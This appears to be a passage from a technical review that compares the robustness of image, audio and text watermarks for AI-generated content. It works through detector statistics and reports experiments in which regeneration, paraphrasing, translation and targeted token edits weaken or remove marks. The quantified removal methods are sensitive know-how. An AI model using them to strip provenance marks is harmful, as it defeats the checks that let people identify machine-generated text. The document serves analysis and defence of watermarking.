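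The false positive rate was 0.1%, measured on pictures without a watermark. An and colleagues combined eight quality measures into one score to compare the damage to the pictures. They scaled each measure so that a tenth of all attacked pictures scored below 0.1 and a tenth above 0.9. The table gives the percentage of watermarked pictures that each detector found, averaged over the attack strengths they tried, and the average loss of quality.

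| Change to the picture | StegaStamp | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 36 | 59 | 38 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Cropping and resizing | 54 | 99.5 | 33 | 0.45–0.46 |
| JPEG | 99.8 | 79 | 93 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Regeneration by an autoencoder | 100 | 52 | 83 | 0.34–0.35 |
| Regeneration by a diffusion model, once | 94 | 0.1 | 61 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Regeneration by a diffusion model, four times | 91 | 0 | 44 | 0.44–0.48 |

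Stable Signature's detector found the mark in nearly every cropped picture. After a single pass through a diffusion model, it flagged 0.1% of the marked pictures, which is no more than its false positive rate. An and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only a special decoder produces the mark, and the diffusion model redraws the picture with a different decoder. StegaStamp showed the opposite pattern, with a detection rate of 94% after regeneration and 36% after rotation. How well a mark survives geometric changes is therefore a poor guide to how well it survives regeneration.

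One pass of regeneration reduced image quality about as much as JPEG compression did. The comparison with rotation is less fair, because some of the eight measures compare pictures pixel by pixel, so every displaced pixel counts as damage even where a viewer would see nothing wrong. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues had already objected to StirMark's pixel-based quality limit for the same reason.

The strength of StegaStamp's mark probably helps it resist regeneration. In the study by Gowal and colleagues, human raters found more added flaws in StegaStamp's images than in those of any other system. A diffusion model treats a visible mark as part of the image to be reproduced, whereas regeneration can provably remove sufficiently faint changes to the pixels. Training may also help. An and colleagues found that Stable Signature withstood rotation and blurring better after they included these changes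 in its training, though image quality fell slightly, and they suggest doing the same with regeneration. Google has done this to some extent, but Gowal and colleagues claim robustness only against weak regeneration models such as autoencoders.

Some marks of Tree-Ring's general type now do much better. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight marks of this type, including Tree-Ring, with five programs that redraw pictures to follow a written description, for instance by changing an object or the style. At a false positive rate of about 1%, detectors found seven of the marks in 98.6% to 100% of the edited pictures, and Tree-Ring in 63% to 80%. After five successive edits with one of the programs, Tree-Ring's detection rate fell to 6%, while the rate for five other marks was still 100%.

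Editing weakened the marks somewhat despite these high detection rates. Lee and Cho also measured the gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked pictures, in standard deviations. For the six marks where this measure was informative, the first edit reduced the gap to between 56% and 70% of its original size. The detectors kept working because the original gap was wide. When Lee and Cho then blurred, compressed or otherwise distorted the edited pictures, the marks with the widest gaps held up best. However, nobody in this experiment tried to remove a mark, and none of the added distortions moved the content, so a determined attacker might do more damage.

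Unlike fine detail, the starting noise influences the layout of the whole picture, and an editing program has to keep much of that layout. This may be why watermarks carried in the starting noise survive a redrawing that erases Stable Signature's.

### Moving the carrier or replacing it

Paraphrase seems closer to regeneration than to a geometric attack. Once "The committee reached a compromise" has become "The members met halfway", the watermarked wording is gone, and a detector has nothing to count even with an exact record of the changes. In Voloshynovskiy and colleagues' classification, this is removal. The methods that made image watermarks withstand rotation all depend on a signal that is still present, so their success gives little reason to expect a similar recovery for text. Stable Signature is a better comparison. Its watermark is carried in the surface detail produced by one generator,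 and a second generator replaces that detail with its own, much as a paraphrasing model replaces words.

Light rewording that keeps most word pairs, however, would weaken a token-level watermark without erasing it, as JPEG compression does to an image mark. Unlike regeneration, which leaves the parts of a picture roughly where they were, a paraphraser may also reorder clauses or merge sentences. The detector can then check surviving words against different green lists from those used to generate them. Paraphrase is therefore mostly replacement, with some desynchronisation.

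Images could also have an advantage because a regenerating model must preserve a picture's coarse structure, and the results of Lee and Cho suggest that this structure can hold a watermark. The counterpart in text would be the meaning, where semantic watermarks embed their signal.

Recent audio watermarks have failed in both ways. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, reproduced nine schemes and tested them with 22 attacks in 109 variants. No scheme withstood every attack. Changing the pitch, which multiplies every frequency by the same factor, reduced the share of correctly recovered bits to below 60% for all nine, while an automatic measure still rated the sound quality as high. This may be repairable, because a detector could search for that single factor, as image detectors do with scale. Three schemes already withstood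 stretching in time, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the repetition of the mark throughout the recording.

Voice conversion, in which a model repeats the same words in another voice, reduced the accuracy of all seven schemes tested to about 50%, no better than guessing. Text-to-speech models given only a marked recording to imitate had the same effect. One scheme, Timbre, survived when Wen and colleagues trained the text-to-speech model on recordings that carried its mark. The new speech contained the mark with nearly every bit intact, apparently because the model had learned the mark as part of the voice.

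## What the two detectors share in statistical theory, and where the carrier makes a difference

The detectors for the Cox image watermark and the green-list text watermark run almost the same statistical test, the first on frequency coefficients and the second on words. Any consequence of the test itself should therefore appear in both media. The differences come from the carrier, and they determine how paraphrasing affects a text watermark.

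### Two sums of weak evidence

The image detector computes sim(W, W\*) = (W · W\*) / √(W\* · W\*), where W is the list of random numbers in the watermark and W\* the list recovered from the picture. The text detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list.

Both formulas divide a sum by its standard deviation in unmarked content. In an image, each coefficient adds the product of its embedded and recovered numbers. In a text, each green token adds 1 − γ and each red token subtracts γ, so the total for unmarked text averages zero. A single contribution is weak evidence of a watermark. With γ = 0.25, for example, about a quarter of the tokens in human writing are green by chance. As contributions accumulate, the signal outgrows the random variation, as described for the Cox mark,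 so both scores grow with the square root of the number of coefficients or tokens.

With suitable settings, the two detectors even give nearly the same score. A perfectly preserved Cox mark of 1,000 coefficients scores about 32. In their first paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also analyse a strict rule that bans red tokens, with half the vocabulary green. Under this rule, all the tokens in a 1,000-token text are green, compared with 500 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of about 32.

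The normal distribution fits the text score less closely than the image score. In theory, a threshold of 3.09 gives a false positive rate of 0.1%, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in their follow-up that they needed a threshold closer to 4 for short texts. However, the text detector does not need an original, because γ alone gives the expected count and its variation, regardless of the text's content.

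The votes in a text also differ greatly in strength. With the usual boost of 2, the software multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If the model considers many tokens equally likely and γ is 0.25, this raises the chance of a green token from 25% to 71%. If one token has a probability of 98%, the chance rises only to about 28%, averaged over the possible green lists. A vote at an open choice is therefore about 17 times as strong as a vote at a nearly forced one.

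Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens that depends on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. For 200-token continuations of news articles, with half the vocabulary green, the bound was 142. The actual average was 159.5, which gives a z-score of 8.4. The detector found 98.4% of these texts at a z-score threshold of 4. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as templated sports results and passages the model had memorised.

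### Noise and misalignment

Suppose compression or another disturbance adds a random error to every number the image detector recovers. If the error has standard deviation s, measured in units of the embedded numbers, the score falls from about √n to about √(n/(1 + s²)). With 1,000 coefficients, an error as large as the mark lowers the score from 32 to 22. An error three times as large lowers it to 10, and one six times as large lowers it to 5.2, just above the level that *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* calls very unlikely to occur by chance. The score therefore falls gradually as noise increases, and a longer mark can make up for the loss.

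Misalignment, by contrast, leaves the mark at full strength but reduces the score to chance, as in the earlier example of eight changes shifted by one place. A longer mark does not help, because the products of mismatched numbers average zero however many there are. Engineers therefore treat the two problems separately. Kirovski and Malvar (2003), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, list preventing desynchronisation as a separate aim from improving robustness.

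Replacing words in a text acts more like noise. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green under the strict rule, and suppose that somebody changes 200 of them. If each token's color depends on the token before it, each change can affect two colors, its own and the next token's. When the person doesn't have the key, about half of these 400 tokens stay green by chance, and the z-score falls from 32 to 19. Somebody with the key could choose replacements that turn all 400 red, but the score would still be 6.3. They estimate that removing the mark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more, even with the key.

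That estimate applies to an unusually strong mark. Ordinary marked text starts with far fewer green tokens, and a paraphrase can change much more than a quarter of the tokens.

### A paraphrase in numbers

In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, we would expect 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If half the tokens are green, the z-score is 8.2, close to the average measured in the news texts.

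Suppose a paraphraser leaves the length unchanged and keeps each token with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A vote survives only if its own token and the h context tokens before it all survive, which has probability 0.7^(h+1). All other votes become random, with a 25% chance of being green.

With h = 1, 49% of the votes survive, so the surplus of green tokens falls from 50 to about 24.5 and the z-score falls to 4.0. With h = 4, only 17% of the votes survive, so the surplus falls to 8.4 and the z-score to 1.4, even though the paraphraser has changed the same share of the words. At a z-score threshold of 4, the detector would find about half of such texts with h = 1 and about 1 in 100 with h = 4. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would find about nine in ten with h = 1 and about one in five with h = 4.

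Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this effect attack amplification, and for the simple rule they recommend a context of only two or three tokens. But a longer context makes the green lists much harder to discover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of one token (h = 1), an outsider needs about 2.5 billion tokens to work out every green list by trial, and each further token of context multiplies that number by 50,000.

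Kirchenbauer and colleagues reduce this conflict by changing how the software computes the seed. One variant looks back four tokens but uses only the farthest one. Each vote then depends on two tokens, so 49% survive, as with h = 1, unless the paraphraser inserts or deletes tokens between them. Another variant hashes each of the four context tokens separately and uses the smallest result as the seed. If two of the four tokens disappear, the seed has an even chance of staying the same, or somewhat less when replacement tokens can produce a smaller number. In the example, about 41% of the votes would survive instead of 17%, and the z-score would be 3.3, but the wording would be less varied.

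Assuming that tokens survive independently understates the strength of the text mark, because people and machines tend to keep whole phrases when they paraphrase. Suppose 140 of the 200 tokens survive, as before, but in 14 unbroken runs of ten. Each run preserves nine votes with h = 1 and six with h = 4, so the z-scores are 5.1 and 3.4. Names and long words have a similar effect, because the model often splits them into several tokens that survive or disappear together.

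The calculation also treats all votes as equal, so its count of surviving word pairs overstates how much of the signal remains. A paraphraser is most likely to replace words that have good alternatives, and those words carry the strongest votes. The phrases that survive are often ones the model had little choice about. This error and the earlier one work in opposite directions, and only experiments can show which is larger.

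### How much text a weakened mark needs

The z-score also tells us how long a text must be for a weak mark to show. Let green tokens be more common than chance by a fraction ε, so that the expected green count is γT(1 + ε). Subtracting γT leaves a surplus of εγT, and the z-score becomes

z = εγT / √(γ(1 − γ)T) = ε√(γT/(1 − γ))

Squaring both sides and solving for T gives the formula in the follow-up by Kirchenbauer and colleagues:

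T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

Halving the surplus therefore quadruples the length needed. In the example, ε starts at 1 because half the tokens are green instead of a quarter. The paraphrase multiplies ε by the share of votes that survive. The table gives the number of tokens at which the average z-score reaches 4.

| Share of tokens that survive | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48 | 48 |
| 90% | 73 | 138 |
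| 70% | 200 | 1,700 |
| 50% | 768 | 49,000 |

About half of the texts at these lengths would still fall below the threshold. To detect nearly all of them, the average score has to be about two standard deviations higher, which takes more than twice as much text.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing will usually dilute a mark instead of removing it, since even a slight surplus of green tokens becomes detectable in a long enough text. The mathematics is correct, but 49,000 tokens is the length of a short novel. The formula also assumes that ε is constant throughout the text. If a paraphraser leaves no sequence of h + 1 tokens intact, ε is zero and the mark can't be detected in a text of any length.

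Length helps text more than images in one respect, because each additional paragraph adds new evidence, while an image contains only the coefficients that the embedder marked. But when an image is out of alignment with the detector, the equivalent of ε is close to zero from the start, even though the mark is intact.

### Why text realigns itself

The Cox detector requires the position of each coefficient, whereas the green-list detector checks each word against a list determined by the words just before it, wherever it appears in the text. This limits the damage from an insertion. If an editor changes "reached a compromise" to "reached a fair compromise", the detector with h = 1 checks "fair" against the list for "a" and "compromise" against the list for "fair". Both results are now random. The word after "compromise" is still checked against the list for "compromise", so its result and all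 later ones are unchanged.

In general, inserting one token produces h + 1 random votes, its own and those of the next h tokens. In the 200-token example, the z-score falls from 8.2 to 8.1 with h = 1 and to 8.0 with h = 4.

If the key instead assigned a green list to each position in the text, inserting a single word at the beginning would move every later token to the wrong list, and the z-score would drop from 8.2 to about zero. Deleting the word would restore the full score. The insertion is the text equivalent of the jitter attack, in which Petitcolas and colleagues deleted or duplicated single samples of a recording. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) ties its mark to positions in a secret random sequence, so its detector has to search for the best alignment between the text and the sequence.

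Reordering has equally little effect on a context-seeded mark. Shuffling the ten sentences of the 200-token text loses practically no votes with h = 1, because the first word of each sentence still follows a full stop and so keeps the same green list. With h = 4, up to three votes at the start of each sentence become random, because their context includes the end of a different sentence, and the z-score falls to about 6.9. A position-keyed mark would become undetectable in every sentence that moved, unless its detector searched for each one.

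Text marks of the usual kind therefore already have what image designers spent years trying to build, a reference that moves with the content. Desynchronisation might still seem to cause much of the damage in a paraphrase. In the worked example with h = 4, 30% of the tokens are gone. Another 53% remain but follow a changed context, so the detector checks them against the wrong lists. These remaining tokens look like an image mark after a geometric attack, since they are present but the detector cannot interpret them.

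The detectors differ in what they would need to undo the damage. For a rotated picture, a detector can try 1,000 angles and keep the best score. To hold the false positive rate at 1%, it has to raise its threshold only from 2.3 to about 4.3. It makes this adjustment once, and the correct angle restores all the votes together.

A changed context has no such common cause. To recover the vote of a word that used to follow "a", the detector has to guess that the missing word was "a", and that guess does not help with any other vote. If it tries four possible words, at least one of the four green lists will contain the token by chance 68% of the time, so a green result is hardly evidence. Insertions are a partial exception, because the old context is still nearby and the detector could skip the added word. But when the paraphraser has replaced the context, the information needed for realignment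 is gone.

Statistical theory thus counts against the mechanism claim for context-seeded marks, because a paraphrase damages them mainly by deleting signal, including the tokens the detector needs to compute the right lists. The claim is more plausible for position-keyed marks, where the signal remains recoverable after an insertion or deletion.

### What better detectors can recover

Realignment is only one way to improve a detector. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) ask how well any test could detect a watermark when some tokens still have their signal, the others are pure noise, and nobody knows which are which.

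They study a different token-level watermark, the Gumbel-max scheme, which Scott Aaronson proposed and OpenAI implemented internally. At each step, the key assigns every token in the vocabulary a random number between 0 and 1. The software then picks a token by a rule that combines these numbers with the model's probabilities and favors tokens with high numbers. Averaged over the random numbers, each token's chance of being picked is exactly its original probability. In unmarked text, the chosen tokens' numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in marked text they cluster near 1. The usual detector turns each number into a score and adds up the scores.

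Li and colleagues generated 400-token watermarked texts from 1,000 prompts, with settings that made the wording fairly predictable. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 87.8% to 64.7% after they replaced a random 5% of the tokens with dictionary synonyms. It fell to 30.2% when they instead replaced the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest watermark signal, which requires the key. Edits much lighter than a paraphrase can therefore make a watermark in predictable text much harder to detect.

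Li and colleagues then derive a limit on detection in very long texts. For a text of n tokens, they assume that the share of tokens with a signal shrinks in proportion to n^(−p), and that the probability of any token other than the model's favourite shrinks in proportion to n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. If q + 2p is greater than 1, no test can reliably tell the edited text from human writing, however long it is. If q + 2p is less than 1, the best possible test's rates of false alarms and missed watermarks both approach zero as the text grows. Detectors that add up scores succeed only under the stricter condition that q + p is less than 1/2.

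For unpredictable text, with q close to 0, both limits give p = 1/2, which is the square-root law again. If one token in √n keeps its signal, a text of n tokens has about √n informative tokens, which is also the size of the random variation. Better detectors help more with predictable text. When q is 0.2, the sum tolerates editing up to p = 0.3 and the best test up to p = 0.4. At 10,000 tokens, these limits would correspond to roughly 6% and 2.5% of the tokens keeping their signal, but the percentages are only a guide because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

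The best possible test requires the extent of the editing and the model's probabilities, which a real detector does not have. Li and colleagues therefore propose a test that finds the largest discrepancy between the whole distribution of the tokens' scores and the distribution expected in unmarked text. This test requires neither piece of information and reaches the same limit, q + 2p = 1.

Petitcolas and Anderson hoped that better detectors would make image watermarks more robust, and better detectors also help text watermarks to some extent. But a better text detector only makes fuller use of the votes that survived, whereas an image detector that restores the alignment recovers the lost ones. A better detector probably helps green lists less, because a vote can only be green or red and has no finer distribution to examine.

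The location of the votes is still useful there. If a 600-token text contains 150 marked tokens, half of them green, and the rest is human-written, the z-score is 3.5 for the whole text but 7.1 for the marked part. The follow-up by Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore includes a detector that searches for the stretch with the highest score. Searching many stretches requires a somewhat higher threshold, and the method helps only if the paraphraser left some passages largely untouched.

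### Near in meaning, far in tokens

All these limits depend on how much the attacker may change. Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan developed a general theory of this kind for image watermarking by treating it as a game. The embedder may change the content by at most D₁ on average, the attacker may then change the marked content by at most D₂, and the detector tries to read the hidden message. The value of the game is the number of bits per coefficient that reach the detector when both sides play optimally. The text-watermarking paper *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs with Fixed and Optimizable Common Randomness* (2026) still cites O'Sullivan's analysis from 2000.

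In the simplest case, the coefficients follow a normal distribution, distance is measured as average squared error, and both limits are small compared with the variation in the picture itself. The value is then about ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂). If both sides have the same limit, half a bit per coefficient gets through. If the attacker's changes may be ten times as large as the embedder's, D₂ is 100 times D₁ and about 0.007 bits per coefficient get through, or about seven bits over 1,000 coefficients. An attacker within these limits can weaken the mark but cannot eliminate it.

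StirMark does not contradict this result, because it does not stay within the limit on squared error. Suppose a picture has fine stripes, with pixel columns that alternate between brightness 100 and 150. Shifting it by one pixel changes every value by 50, a squared error of 2,500 per pixel, yet the picture looks the same. Changing each pixel by 3 steps would give a squared error of only 9 per pixel. A slightly bent picture can therefore look almost the same as the original and still have a very large squared error, so a guarantee about small squared errors does not apply.

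Paraphrase exploits the same kind of mismatch. The usual distance between texts is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Changing "The committee reached a compromise" to "The members met halfway" takes four word edits and barely changes the meaning, whereas replacing "a" with "no" takes one edit and reverses it. Guarantees for text watermarks often hold up to a certain proportion of edited tokens, which a thorough paraphrase exceeds.

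The history of image watermarks is a good guide to text watermarks in this respect. Designers of both proved or argued that their marks withstand small changes to the carrier, but people can make large changes to an image or a text that viewers or readers still accept.

An image detector can undo a rotation or a slight bend, which makes the squared error small again. Paraphrase is harder to reverse because no short list of transformations turns "met halfway" back into "reached a compromise". The theory of text watermarks therefore needs a different distance, based on meaning.

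In *PASA* (2026), the detector again has to decide whether a text is statistically independent of a secret random sequence, but the attacker may alter the text in any way that preserves its meaning. The designer tries to minimise the share of marked texts that the detector misses, while keeping the false positive rate below a chosen limit for every possible human text.

Such a guarantee depends on how meaning is measured. For images, squared error has an exact definition, even if it matches human perception poorly, but two readers may disagree about whether "met halfway" keeps the full meaning of "reached a compromise". A strict measure would exclude many paraphrases that people use in practice, and a loose one would allow the attacker to replace nearly every word.

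Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest a standard based on effort instead of distance. Because anyone can escape detection by rewriting a text from scratch, they ask only that removing the mark take about as much effort as producing the text without the marked model. A watermark meets that standard if removing it requires rewriting the essay by hand. Paraphrasing the essay with a second, unmarked language model takes almost no effort, but if that model could have written an equally good essay, the marked model wasn't needed. The standard therefore matters most when the paraphrasing model can reword the text but couldn't have written it.

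## Paraphrase experiments on token-level watermarks

How much of a token-level watermark survives a paraphrase depends on how many phrases people and programs keep when they reword a text, and how much of the signal those phrases carry. Statistical theory does not determine either quantity, so researchers have measured the watermark's survival directly since 2023. Much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from differences in the length of the texts and the strictness of the detection threshold.

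### DIPPER and the reliability study

In March 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues published *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, which introduced DIPPER, a language model with 11 billion parameters built only to paraphrase. DIPPER rewords several sentences at a time. One setting controls how much of the wording changes, and another controls how much the order changes.

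Krishna and colleagues used DIPPER against several kinds of detector. According to Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, paraphrasing made most detectors less effective, and watermarking held up best. Krishna and colleagues nevertheless recommended retrieval, in which the company that runs a model stores everything the model generates and compares suspect texts with it.

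Three months later, Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their reliability study, which was more favourable to watermarks. They generated text with Meta's LLaMA-7B, using a context of one token, a green list of a quarter of the vocabulary and the usual boost of 2. They then paraphrased some of the texts with DIPPER and others with GPT-3.5, a version of the model then behind ChatGPT. They tried several instructions for GPT-3.5, including some that told it not to reuse any pair of words from the original, and kept the one that weakened the watermark most.

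Before the rewording, the AUC was above 0.999. Afterwards it was still above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that started with 600. Both programs shortened the longer texts, DIPPER to about 500 tokens and GPT-3.5, which often summarised instead of paraphrasing, to about 300. Halving a text lowers its z-score by about 30% even if the share of green tokens stays the same, so the shortening caused part of the drop in detection.

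Kirchenbauer and colleagues also asked 14 graduate students with writing experience to remove the watermark from text while keeping its length and content. The text consisted of answers to questions from a Reddit forum, written by Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned for conversation. The best performers could win one of three $100 gift certificates. The students' rewrites scored well above the threshold for an expert paraphrase on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

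The students weakened the watermark more than either program did, removing most of the signal. Their rewrites still passed the detection threshold after about 800 tokens (roughly 600 English words) on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the length formula, that length corresponds to about 32 green tokens in every 100, compared with 25 in unmarked text.

### Two verdicts from compatible data

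Krishna and colleagues judged detectors on passages of a few hundred tokens at a 1% false positive rate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly reported AUC, and argued that detectors should be judged by how much text they need. The same watermark can look broken or reliable depending on these choices alone.

If 200-token paraphrases average 32% green tokens, as the students' rewrites did, their average z-score is about 2.1. Assuming the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is 0.93, but the detector finds only about 42% of such texts at a 1% false positive rate and fewer than 2% at a rate of 1 in 100,000. For 800-token texts with the same share of green tokens, the detection rate at 1% false positives rises to about 97%.

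The table converts other values under the same assumption.

| AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 16% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 54% |

The conversion is only approximate, since the scores of real texts vary more than this. But it shows how a detector can have an AUC "above 0.85" and still miss four out of five texts. The AUC gives equal weight to every possible threshold, including many at which the detector would wrongly flag a large share of human-written texts.

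Rastogi and Pruthi watermarked 200-token passages from LLaMA-7B with Unigram, which uses the same green list at every position, and then used DIPPER to change the wording heavily. The detector found 62.8% of the paraphrases at a 1% false positive rate and 92.1% of the same paraphrases at 10%.

The two groups also largely agreed about retrieval. In the tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, retrieval did at least as well as the watermark on texts that DIPPER or GPT-3.5 had reworded. The watermark did better on marked passages pasted into a longer human text, because the surrounding text makes the whole document less similar to any stored text.

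### Later tests on open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the software that favours green tokens, so several recent schemes train the preference into the model itself. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four watermarks of this kind in LLaMA3-8B. One was an ordinary green-list watermark that the model had learned by imitation. Another was their own scheme, OpenMark, in which the model and the detector learn the favoured words together.

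When DIPPER reworded the text at its stronger setting without reordering it, the AUC was 0.86 for the learned green-list watermark and 0.90 for OpenMark. Adding moderate reordering lowered the AUC of the four watermarks by a further 0.02 to 0.06. Reordering therefore added little to the damage from rewording, as the theory predicts for watermarks whose reference moves with the text.

Xue and colleagues then had Qwen3.5-9B, a newer general-purpose model, rewrite 200-token texts once or three times in a row. They set the detection threshold on human writing to give a false positive rate of about 1%, and did not adjust it afterwards.

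te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, tested a watermark for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. te Lintelo and colleagues trained three secret experts to favour the words on a green list. To check a text, their detector runs it through the marked model, notes where the router chooses those three experts, and scores only the words that follow.

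A paraphrase can damage this watermark by replacing green words and by changing which experts the router chooses, so that the detector may skip a green word that survived. The second kind of damage resembles desynchronisation. Because te Lintelo and colleagues did not measure the two separately, their results do not show how much of the loss the second kind caused.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct paraphrased texts of 300 tokens. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1, the paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored only 0.13, so the paraphraser kept much more than the topic. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts without a watermark.

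The table gives the percentage of marked texts that each detector found at a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Test | Model and watermark | Tokens | Paraphraser | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and Pruthi | LLaMA-7B, Unigram | 200 | DIPPER, light rewording | 99.3 | 88.7 |
| Rastogi and Pruthi | LLaMA-7B, Unigram | 200 | DIPPER, heavy rewording | 99.3 | 62.8 |
| Xue and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B, learned green list | 200 | Qwen3.5-9B, once | 83 | 25 |
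| Xue and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B, learned green list | 200 | Qwen3.5-9B, three times | 83 | 12 |
| Xue and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B, OpenMark | 200 | Qwen3.5-9B, once | 92 | 32 |
| Xue and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B, OpenMark | 200 | Qwen3.5-9B, three times | 92 | 17 |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | OLMoE, three marked experts | 300 | Qwen2.5-7B, once | 95.3 | 34.9 |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, three marked experts | 300 | Qwen2.5-7B, once | 91.6 | 57.0 |

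Unigram's relatively good result under DIPPER fits the theory. Its list never changes, so a word that survives paraphrasing counts the same way towards detection even if its neighbours change. But the rows differ in too many respects to rank the watermarks fairly. The last two rows differ only in the model, yet the watermark with the higher detection rate before paraphrasing had a much lower rate than the other afterwards.

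An even larger difference between models appears in WaterPark, a benchmark by Liang and colleagues (2025). According to its figures, as cited in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026), the detection rate for the green-list watermark under the same attack conditions was 85.8% for text from OPT, an older model, and 33.4% for text from LLaMA3. A good result on an old model is therefore weak evidence that a watermark will hold up on a newer one. One possible reason for the difference is that stronger models often assign a higher probability to the most likely next word, which leaves less room for a watermark.

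### How SynthID-Text chooses words

The tests so far concern watermarks that make some words more likely than they would otherwise be. Google's SynthID-Text instead changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between plausible words. Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude, and its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey".

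The software makes such choices with a tournament. In the simplest version, it draws two candidates from the model's next-token distribution, possibly the same word twice. It uses the secret key and the few preceding words to assign every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, as if by coin toss. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and ties are broken at random. The full method draws more candidates and runs several rounds, with new values in each.

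Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time the two draws are the same word, which has a 1 with probability 1/2. The other half of the time they differ, and the winner has a 1 unless both words have a 0, so the probability is 3/4. Overall, the winner has a 1 in 62.5% of cases instead of 50%. "Overcast" still wins half the time averaged over many contexts, because the key is equally likely to favour either word.

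If the model instead gives one word a probability of 98%, both draws are nearly always that word, and the share of 1s rises only to about 51%. SynthID-Text therefore depends on the model having several plausible next words just as much as a green-list watermark does. Later rounds add less evidence than earlier ones because the surviving candidates are more often the same word.

The detector recalculates the values from the key and the text, then averages them. The average should be close to 0.5 in unmarked text and somewhat higher in marked text. Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that the average in unmarked text roughly follows a normal distribution. The detector can therefore calculate how likely a given high average is to occur by chance. Because each value depends on several preceding words, replacing one word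 changes its own value and those of the next few words.

### SynthID-Text after rewording

Outsiders cannot test Google's system thoroughly because its detector gives only a yes-or-no result for text from Gemini models. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) therefore used an open-source version of SynthID-Text with Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. According to Tamim and Khan, paraphrasing ended detection for four of the study's five prompts.

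Tamim and Khan ran a larger test with the same open-source software. They generated 30 texts with each of three watermarks: the original green list, Unigram and SynthID-Text. They then had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, paraphrase each text up to 15 times, and kept 846 paraphrases that passed checks on similarity of meaning, amount of change and length. When the detector had recognised the original text, it missed 100 of 100 paraphrases for the green list, 41 of 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text.

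These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, despite their resemblance to the complete failures in the StirMark tests. Before any paraphrasing, the detectors recognised only 9 of the 30 green-list texts, 5 of the Unigram texts and 6 of the SynthID-Text texts. Most of the watermarks were therefore too faint to detect from the start, and many of the rest probably passed by a small margin. The 200 paraphrases also come from only 20 original texts. For the green-list watermarks, the threshold was a z-score of 4, which is much stricter than a threshold that allows 1% false positives. The test shows that a light attack can push a weak mark below a strict threshold, but it provides little evidence about strong marks in long texts.

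WaterPark provides a better baseline, because its detector found 99.8% of SynthID-Text texts before any changes. Tamim and Khan report that it found 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. A single rewrite by ChatGPT lowered the detection rate below 30% for all ten watermarks in the benchmark.

Anthropic gives no test results for Claude's watermark but expects the same general pattern. Light editing will probably not remove the mark completely, but a rewrite that replaces every word will.

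### Translation, word order and the cost in quality

In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) compared paraphrase with translation and cruder changes. They generated texts from 100 prompts and marked them with Unigram, SynthID-Text or a cryptographic watermark. They used the free program MarianMT to translate each text into French, German or Spanish and back into English. For paraphrase, they used BART and Pegasus, two language models released years before ChatGPT.

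The table gives average scores. The last two columns are for texts with the Unigram watermark, and the similarity measure compares each altered text with its watermarked original.

| Change to the text | Unigram, z-score | SynthID-Text, average value | Similarity | Grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.563 | 1.00 | 3.4 |
| Translation and back | 6.0–6.5 | 0.526–0.530 | 0.95–0.96 | 2.3–3.8 |
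| Paraphrase by BART | 4.22 | 0.544 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Paraphrase by Pegasus | 0.93 | 0.538 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Swapping words | 7.31 | 0.512 | 0.92 | 9.5 |
| Deleting words | 6.08 | 0.514 | 0.91 | 5.2 |
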